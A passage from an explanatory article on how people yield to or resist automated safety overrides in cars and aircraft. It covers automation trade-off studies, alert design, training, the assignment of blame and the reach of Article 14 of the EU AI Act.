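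Many of the experiments didn't report effect sizes, so the team ranked the systems within each experiment by degree of automation and by score, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of +1 means that more automation always went with a higher score, and −1 means that it always went with a lower one.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
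| **Performance while the automation worked** | 16 | +0.51 |
| **Performance after it failed and people took over** | 9 | −0.34 |
| **Awareness of the situation** | 11 | −0.29 |
| **Workload people reported** | 12 | −0.24 (not quite significant) |

Wickens and others call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall further. The correlations show how consistent the direction was but not how much performance changed, so they can't show whether the everyday gains outweigh the occasional losses.

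The effect seemed strongest when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action, where the correlation for performance after a failure was −0.90. This is the most relevant result for overrides, which nearly always choose the action. But the team's table gives results after a failure for only two of the six experiments in that comparison, and Onnasch and her co-author Dietrich Manzey had helped to run both. The correlation is a reason to investigate further, but the evidence for it is much too weak to support a design rule.

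Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the engineer David Kaber, doubt that such results can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they consider fundamentally different from simple systems. Kaber himself was concerned that results varied too much between experiments. Wickens (2017) answered in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that the trade-off is still useful to designers and that simplifying or extending the model can address some of Kaber's objections.

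Jamieson and Skraaning later reported no such trade-off among operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in 2020 that the study hadn't properly tested what happens when automation fails. Trained operators who work in teams may cope better than students, but a test without a suitable failure can't show that they do.

The experiments also differ from most overrides because participants had to resume a task that automation had done for some time and then stopped doing. A driver whose car brakes for a shadow has usually been driving all along. The closest match to the experiments is probably a driver who has been using automatic steering and cruise control for an hour when something goes wrong.

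### Endsley's warning about AI

*Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) extends Bainbridge's argument to systems that learn from data. Endsley repeats her earlier point, which she called the automation conundrum, that the more a machine does and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to know what is going on and be able to take over.

Better automation can reduce accidents even when it makes operators worse at catching failures. Suppose, with invented figures, that a machine fails in 1 of every 100 situations and its operator catches 80% of the failures. One situation in 500 then goes wrong. If a better machine fails in 1 of every 10,000 and the operator catches only 20%, one in 12,500 goes wrong, so the machine and operator together are 25 times as safe. An operator who used to miss 20% of failures can at worst miss all of them, a fivefold increase, so a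 machine that fails less than a fifth as often is still an improvement, provided its failures are no more harmful. The danger is greatest when a small gain in reliability causes a large loss of attention.

Endsley lists five ironies of AI. Some concern chatbots, such as how confident language can hide an unreliable answer, and her examples from 2023 are dated. The two that matter more for overrides are that a system that learns is hard to understand and that it may change over time, which can make an operator's experience of it out of date. For example, a driver who has learned that the car brakes for shadows under one bridge may find that it no longer does after a software update.

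Her other relevant irony is that automation can make people less able to compensate for its weaknesses. People normally look harder when they think they have lost track of a situation. But in a review of 37 studies, Endsley found very little relationship between how aware people thought they were and how aware they actually were. Someone who doesn't know they have lost track has no reason to look harder, or to doubt their own judgement when they resist an override.

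Endsley cites a 2023 study by Nordhoff and colleagues in which 46% of Tesla drivers believed that Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported more complacency and 21% reported relying on it too much. These percentages don't establish the contradiction she sees in them, because the 46% and the 45% could be entirely different drivers. She also suggests, more convincingly, that drivers may be more aware at some times, because they are free to look around, and less aware at others.

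Research on drivers' attention is also less consistent than the conundrum suggests. Vasta and Biondi (2025) report in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that some earlier studies found that drivers look away from the road much more often when the car is helping to drive, while others did not.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies Bainbridge's idea to the researchers who study these problems. They often treat variation in how people work as a fault to remove through training, procedures, design or more automation, although those remedies work only if people adapt them to circumstances. Variation was useful when the Lion Air crew stopped MCAS without knowing what it was, but not when the Three Mile Island operators turned down a cooling system that was working.

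### Do rare overrides cause the same loss?

An override that rarely acts should damage skill much less than an autopilot does. Automatic emergency braking leaves the driver to steer, brake and watch the road on every trip, and a TCAS resolution advisory (RA) requires the pilot to fly the manoeuvre. None of the studies described here directly compared rare overrides with continuous automation, so this is an inference from how skills fade.

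Even rare overrides take away some practice. A driver whose car always brakes in time may never learn how close they came to a crash, and pilots with envelope protection seldom have to recover from the edge of a stall on their own. People get little practice at these recoveries anyway, so the loss is probably small until the protection fails. Then it could matter a great deal, as it did for the crew near Perpignan who were relying on stall protection that frozen sensors had disabled.

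Because overrides are rare, people also hardly ever practise responding to them. A pilot who goes years between resolution advisories can't learn from experience which ones are false. People who use continuous automation can at least learn something about how it usually behaves.

The worst combination is probably a rare override on top of automation that runs all the time. An airline pilot may spend most of a flight supervising the autopilot, and then have to judge a sudden command or an unexpected dive using skills that have faded from disuse.

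### Taking more risk because the machine is there

People may also offset some of a safety system's benefit by behaving less carefully, which researchers call risk compensation. Much of the best-known evidence concerns anti-lock braking systems, which keep the wheels from locking by briefly and repeatedly releasing the brakes, even while the driver presses the pedal.

In a study of a Munich taxi company in the 1980s, cabs with anti-lock brakes had no fewer accidents than otherwise identical cabs without them. Observers who rode as passengers, without knowing which cabs had the system, saw riskier driving in the cabs that did. In Oslo, Fridulv Sagberg and colleagues (1997) found that taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle ahead more closely. Airbags made no clear difference. Drivers may have adapted only to the brakes because they can feel them working on a slippery road, whereas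 they don't feel an airbag until they crash.

Emergency braking is more like an airbag, because most drivers rarely feel it, and it seems to keep most of its benefit. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found in 2017 that cars with both forward collision warning and automatic braking had about half as many crashes into the vehicle ahead as cars without them. That figure already includes the effect of any extra risks those drivers took. The result is weaker evidence about drivers who have never driven without automatic braking.

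The evidence on pilots comes mostly from their own accounts. One F-16 test pilot, for example, reported feeling more comfortable flying lower with Auto GCAS. Flying lower can be part of a fighter pilot's mission, but it becomes a mistake if the pilot relies on a recovery that the system can't make, or has forgotten that someone switched the system off.

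## What helps people yield and resist at the right times

Varied, unannounced practice has some of the best experimental support. In one simulator test, nine of ten pilots who had trained this way landed on the runway after an unfamiliar combination of failures, compared with two of ten whose training had been predictable. Graded alerts reduce needless responses more reliably than they reduce missed dangers, and explanations sometimes make people accept wrong advice. The evidence for better ways to cancel an override comes mostly from accidents. Nearly all the experiments involved advice, alarms or equipment failures, so estimates of how much each remedy would help with an actual override are partly guesswork.

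### Alerts that show how likely the danger is

Most overrides give people the same signal no matter how strong the evidence is. A graded alert has levels, such as yellow for a possible danger and red for a probable one.

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, tested this with 44 students in a simulated chemical plant. The students calculated orders for chemicals while an automated system checked 100 containers, about 30 of them faulty. After each alert, they had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, with no evidence except the alert itself. Each version of the system gave 68 alerts:

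| Levels of alert | Number of alerts | Share that were true | Alerts students acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red only** | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| **Yellow and red** | 52 yellow, 16 red | 29% yellow, 88% red | 12 yellow, 16 red |
| **Yellow, amber and red** | 34 yellow, 18 amber, 16 red | 18% yellow, 50% amber, 88% red | 1 yellow, 12 amber, 16 red |

At these rates, students who saw only red alerts would have made about 22 needless repairs and ignored about 13 real faults. With two alert levels, they would have made about 10 needless repairs and ignored about 12 faults, and with three levels, about 9 of each. Both graded systems clearly reduced needless repairs, but the difference in missed faults wasn't statistically significant.

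Ignoring the yellow alerts was sensible here because a needless repair and a missed fault carried the same penalty for the students. If a missed fault had done 20 times as much harm as a needless repair, they should have acted on any alert with more than about a 5% chance of being true, which includes every yellow one. Graded collision warnings could therefore do harm if drivers learned to treat yellow as safe.

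The students also knew much more about their alarm than most drivers know about their brakes. The experimenters had them practise on 100 containers with feedback on their mistakes, then told them how often each colour was right.

A simpler change, having a single alarm wait for stronger evidence, may work as well. *Do we really need more stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2019) compared such an alarm with graded alerts. The alarm itself missed more dangers, but people using it missed the fewest overall, presumably because they took it more seriously. Automatic brakes would gain less from waiting because they act without the driver's agreement. They would benefit mainly if fewer drivers cancelled the braking or switched the system off.

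Adding levels to an alert doesn't always help. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a 2007 study by Wickens and Colcombe, had student pilots watch for nearby traffic while doing a task similar to flying. A three-level alert worked no better than a two-level one.

### Showing what the machine senses and intends

In this research, transparency means showing people a machine's goals, reasons or predictions. It generally helps people use the machine's advice more accurately, but it seems to help least when they have learned to expect the machine to be right.

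Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, had 193 people choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions, with an automated aid recommending one. Its recommendations were correct on 65% of missions for some participants and 90% for others. Everyone saw the aid's scores for each vehicle, and half also saw how it had calculated them.

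People who saw the calculations made faster and more accurate decisions. The calculations also kept people from rejecting more correct advice from an unreliable aid than from a reliable one, but people still accepted more wrong advice from the reliable aid. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people check a reliable aid less. If so, they may not read the calculations closely enough to find the mistake.

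Explanations can also make people too willing to accept advice. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) describe earlier experiments in which more transparency made people more likely to accept advice in general. In one, by Bhaskara and colleagues, people accepted more wrong advice and became worse at telling right advice from wrong. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that when people used an AI system to classify reviews and answer law-school admission questions, explanations made them more likely to accept the system's answers, right or wrong.

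Tatasciore and colleagues also tested whether it helps to show how confident an automated aid is. Their 131 students used an aid that was right 75% of the time, and about half saw each recommendation labelled "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When the aid's confidence was lower, students rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice. Overall, those who saw the labels did no better than those who didn't.

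This seems to conflict with the results for graded alerts, but the students in the chemical plant had no other information to rely on. In the vehicle task, people could check the recommendation themselves, so a confidence label added less. Someone facing an override often has no time to check, which makes a graded signal more valuable in principle, but they also have little time to read the signal.

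Time is the main obstacle to using these findings for overrides. Gegoff's participants had up to 60 seconds for each decision, while a pilot should begin to follow a resolution advisory within five seconds. An explanation of an override therefore has to be readable at a glance or come before the machine acts, like the arrowheads that warn F-16 pilots of an automatic pull-up.

An explanation based on the same false sensor reading that triggered an override will also be false. If a message on the 737 MAX had said that MCAS was lowering the nose because the angle of attack was too high, the crew would have known which system was acting, but they would have had a wrong reason to let it continue. Showing both sensors' conflicting readings would have given the Ethiopian crew evidence that the data was faulty. No experiment described here compared these two kinds of display during an override.

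### Practice without warning

Pilots can carry out even a procedure they have just rehearsed badly when they don't expect to need it. *Managing startle and surprise in the cockpit* (Landman, 2019) describes an experiment in which 20 pilots had refresher training on recovering from a particular loss of control. They followed the procedure less closely when the loss of control was unexpected than when they knew it was coming.

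In another experiment, which Landman and colleagues first published in 2018, 20 airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures in a simulated light twin-engined aircraft. Each flew 14 practice runs, lasting about 30 minutes in total. Ten knew in advance which failure was coming and how to respond, and they repeated nearly identical runs. For the other ten, the researchers mixed the failures and varied details such as the wind. They told these pilots only that something would go wrong, and explained each failure after its first run.

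All 20 pilots then took a surprise test. One engine lost power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised handling each problem, but not landing with both, which required either extra speed or very little engine power.

| Result of the surprise test | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| **Landed on the runway** | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
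| **Landed elsewhere** | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| **Lost control in the air** | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Three pilots in the predictable group added power as they lost control, which made the problem worse.

Varied practice may help pilots only with problems related to the ones they have practised. In a separate test, the airspeed display gradually began to read too low. Pilots with varied practice took an average of 118 seconds to identify the fault and the others took 136, which was not a clear difference. This fault is closer to the kind that causes false interventions. Training for false interventions should therefore probably include examples of them, rather than rely on general practice at being surprised.

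The tests came straight after the practice, so they can't show whether the gains last. A 1998 review by Winfred Arthur and colleagues found that skills generally decline a great deal over a year without practice. Pilots go about eight years between RAs, so a single course is unlikely to be enough.

Some evidence supports letting people experience a machine's mistakes during training. In the 2008 life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students who had seen the aid make wrong diagnoses during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard that it could make them. They still didn't always check enough. The experiment had only 24 participants, and checking more doesn't necessarily mean that people will resist at the right time.

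Practice with false interventions could also teach people to resist too often. If half of the interventions in a simulator are false but only one in 30 is false in service, a trainee may greatly overestimate the real rate. Instructors can reduce this risk by stating that rate, including plenty of justified interventions, and teaching the specific signs of a false one.

A checklist can help with slower decisions. Landman and colleagues taught 12 airline pilots to calm down, observe the instruments, outline the problem and then lead with a plan, and compared them with 12 who hadn't learned these steps. The pilots with the checklist made better decisions but responded worse in the first moments, partly because some used it too early. Pausing to work through the steps might help a crew deal with an aircraft that keeps lowering its nose after they have regained control, but it would be harmful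 at the start of a resolution advisory (RA).

There is less evidence that feedback after real events helps. It could help because the outcome alone can teach the wrong lesson. A driver who yields to justified braking sees no crash and may conclude that the car braked for nothing. A pilot who climbs too gently during a resolution advisory usually lands safely and may think the response was correct. Recorded flight data can show the pilot how strongly they responded, and a recording from the car's cameras could show the driver what the car had detected. But these records don't always show whether the intervention was necessary.

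### Cancelling an override and getting control back

Accidents suggest some useful changes to controls, but experimenters have tested only parts of them.

| Design feature | Where the evidence comes from | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| **One quick, familiar way to cancel** | Mostly inferred from accidents, with some tests of cancelling by counter-steering | People also cancel justified interventions |
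| **No silent reactivation** | Inferred from accidents | A system that stays off can't help later |
| **Gradual return of control** | Tests of drivers taking over from automation | A mistaken action lasts longer |

Lufthansa 1829 is a good argument for a single cancel control, but people may not be able to use one in time. In the German Aerospace Center's simulator, every driver cancelled the false steering by counter-steering, but too late to stay in the lane.

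How easy it should be to cancel an automated safety action depends on how quickly a mistake becomes serious. The operators at Three Mile Island had time to look for more evidence before turning down the emergency cooling, so requiring them to check the temperature first would have been reasonable. A driver whose car is steering into oncoming traffic doesn't have time for a second step, so the car shouldn't require confirmation before the driver can take over.

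Once a person has cancelled an intervention, the machine shouldn't quietly start again on the same evidence. The clearest example is the 737 MAX, whose original MCAS could undo each correction seconds later. But a system that stays off is also a danger. Some European airline flights apparently left RAs switched off by mistake. A sensible compromise is to show clearly that the protection is off, and to let it return only when the person restores it or at a predictable point, such as the next time the car starts, as European speed assistance already does. Both parts of this compromise are inferred from experience, and no experiment described here tested them together.

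Taking back control is difficult even without an emergency. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to take over from an automated car when nothing urgent was happening. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers' steering took about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilize after they took over. So if a machine returns full control at a fixed moment, some people will not be ready.

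Continued help from the machine can make it easier to take back control, as gentle steering help did for distracted drivers in Morales-Alvarez's experiment. But the machine in that experiment was guiding drivers the right way. If it is steering the wrong way, returning control gradually prolongs the mistake. Fading the machine's share of control evenly from full to zero over two seconds affects the steering about as much in total as leaving it in full control for one more second.

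How quickly the machine hands back control should depend on why it is doing so. When it finishes a manoeuvre that the person has accepted, it can return control gradually to give them time to adjust. When the person is actively resisting, it should usually release control at once. This is only a design inference, with the important exception that drivers also reflexively resist justified steering in the first second.

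### How blame changes the choice

A person deciding whether to resist an override may think about who will be blamed as well as what will prevent harm. Concern about blame can change the decision even when nobody is acting dishonestly.

The threshold formula can include blame. Suppose that yielding to a false intervention does 10 units of harm and resisting a justified one does 20, so people should yield if the danger is more than 33% likely to be real. If the operator would also lose their job for wrongly resisting, and counts that loss as another 40 units of harm, their own threshold falls to 10/70, or about 14%. In the worked example, the chance of real danger was about 17% when the operator saw no hazard. That is above 14% but below 33%, so the operator would yield for self-protection even though resisting would do less harm on average.

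Blame for yielding makes people more likely to resist. A test driver who expects to be held responsible for any crash may take over even when the machine would have handled the situation better.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that a human operator can take the blame for a machine's failure despite having had limited control over it. Her term for this common way of assigning blame comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation and moves attention away from designers and managers.

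Her examples include Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The angle then became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading, which stopped the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again. News reports focused more on the pilots' failure to understand the situation than on the sensors, which Airbus had already begun replacing on other aircraft.

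In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to classify her correctly, and the Volvo's own emergency braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The safety driver, who police said had been streaming a television show, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

The safety driver's case also shows the limits of Elish's idea. Operators can be at fault and still receive more than their fair share of the blame. Elish acknowledges that operators contributed to the Three Mile Island accident, and she notes that some failures don't follow the pattern of blaming the operator. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the public learned of it only after investigators spent months tracing the cause, and newspapers blamed the computer.

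Elish chose her cases to illustrate an argument, so they can't show how common the pattern is. In a more direct test in 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues described to people fatal crashes of cars that a human and a machine controlled together. When only one had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. This supports Elish's concern, but only when the human also did something wrong.

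Expecting blame may also lead people to yield. In 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. If an AI system had recommended standard care, people judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. If the system had recommended unusual care, rejecting it gave the doctor no similar protection. A doctor who expects such judgements has a reason to follow the system's advice, at least when it is conventional.

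Accountability can improve decisions, depending on what people are accountable for. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students who were told they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors. In a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, telling airline pilots that they were accountable made no clear difference, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Those pilots may have been more careful in general.

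These results favour judging people on the evidence they had and whether they checked it properly when there was time. Punishing every wrong decision to resist would push people to yield too often, and punishing every wrong decision to yield would do the reverse. A pilot who follows a false RA under an "always follow" rule should not be blamed for it, and whoever wrote the rule should answer for any bad result it produces.

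### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes uses such as hiring and some safety components of products and infrastructure. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate for the system, the people overseeing it must be able to:

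- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it isn't working properly
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely on its output automatically
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state with a button or similar procedure

A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

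Awareness of automation bias is probably the weakest of these safeguards if it only means telling people about the bias. Warning Skitka's students about such errors didn't help them notice events that the aid failed to announce. The article also explicitly mentions only the mistake of relying on a machine too much, not that of resisting one that is right, although understanding the system's abilities should help people avoid both.

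These duties don't apply yet. The 2026 Digital Omnibus, an EU law that amended the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, such as hiring and the control of water or electricity supplies. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives both dates.

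Even then, Article 14 won't cover most of the overrides discussed here. The Act leaves cars, trucks, motorcycles, tractors, trains, marine equipment and drones to separate EU product laws, and crewed civil aircraft to aviation safety law. It also excludes purely military systems, such as the one that pulls up F-16s. Older systems that only follow rules written by engineers, such as TCAS, probably don't count as AI under the Act.

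Article 14 may still affect vehicles and aircraft indirectly. The Act amended several transport laws so that the European Commission must consider the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, when it writes future rules for AI safety components. Until the Commission writes those rules, Article 14 gives drivers in Europe no right to override an automatic brake or steering system.
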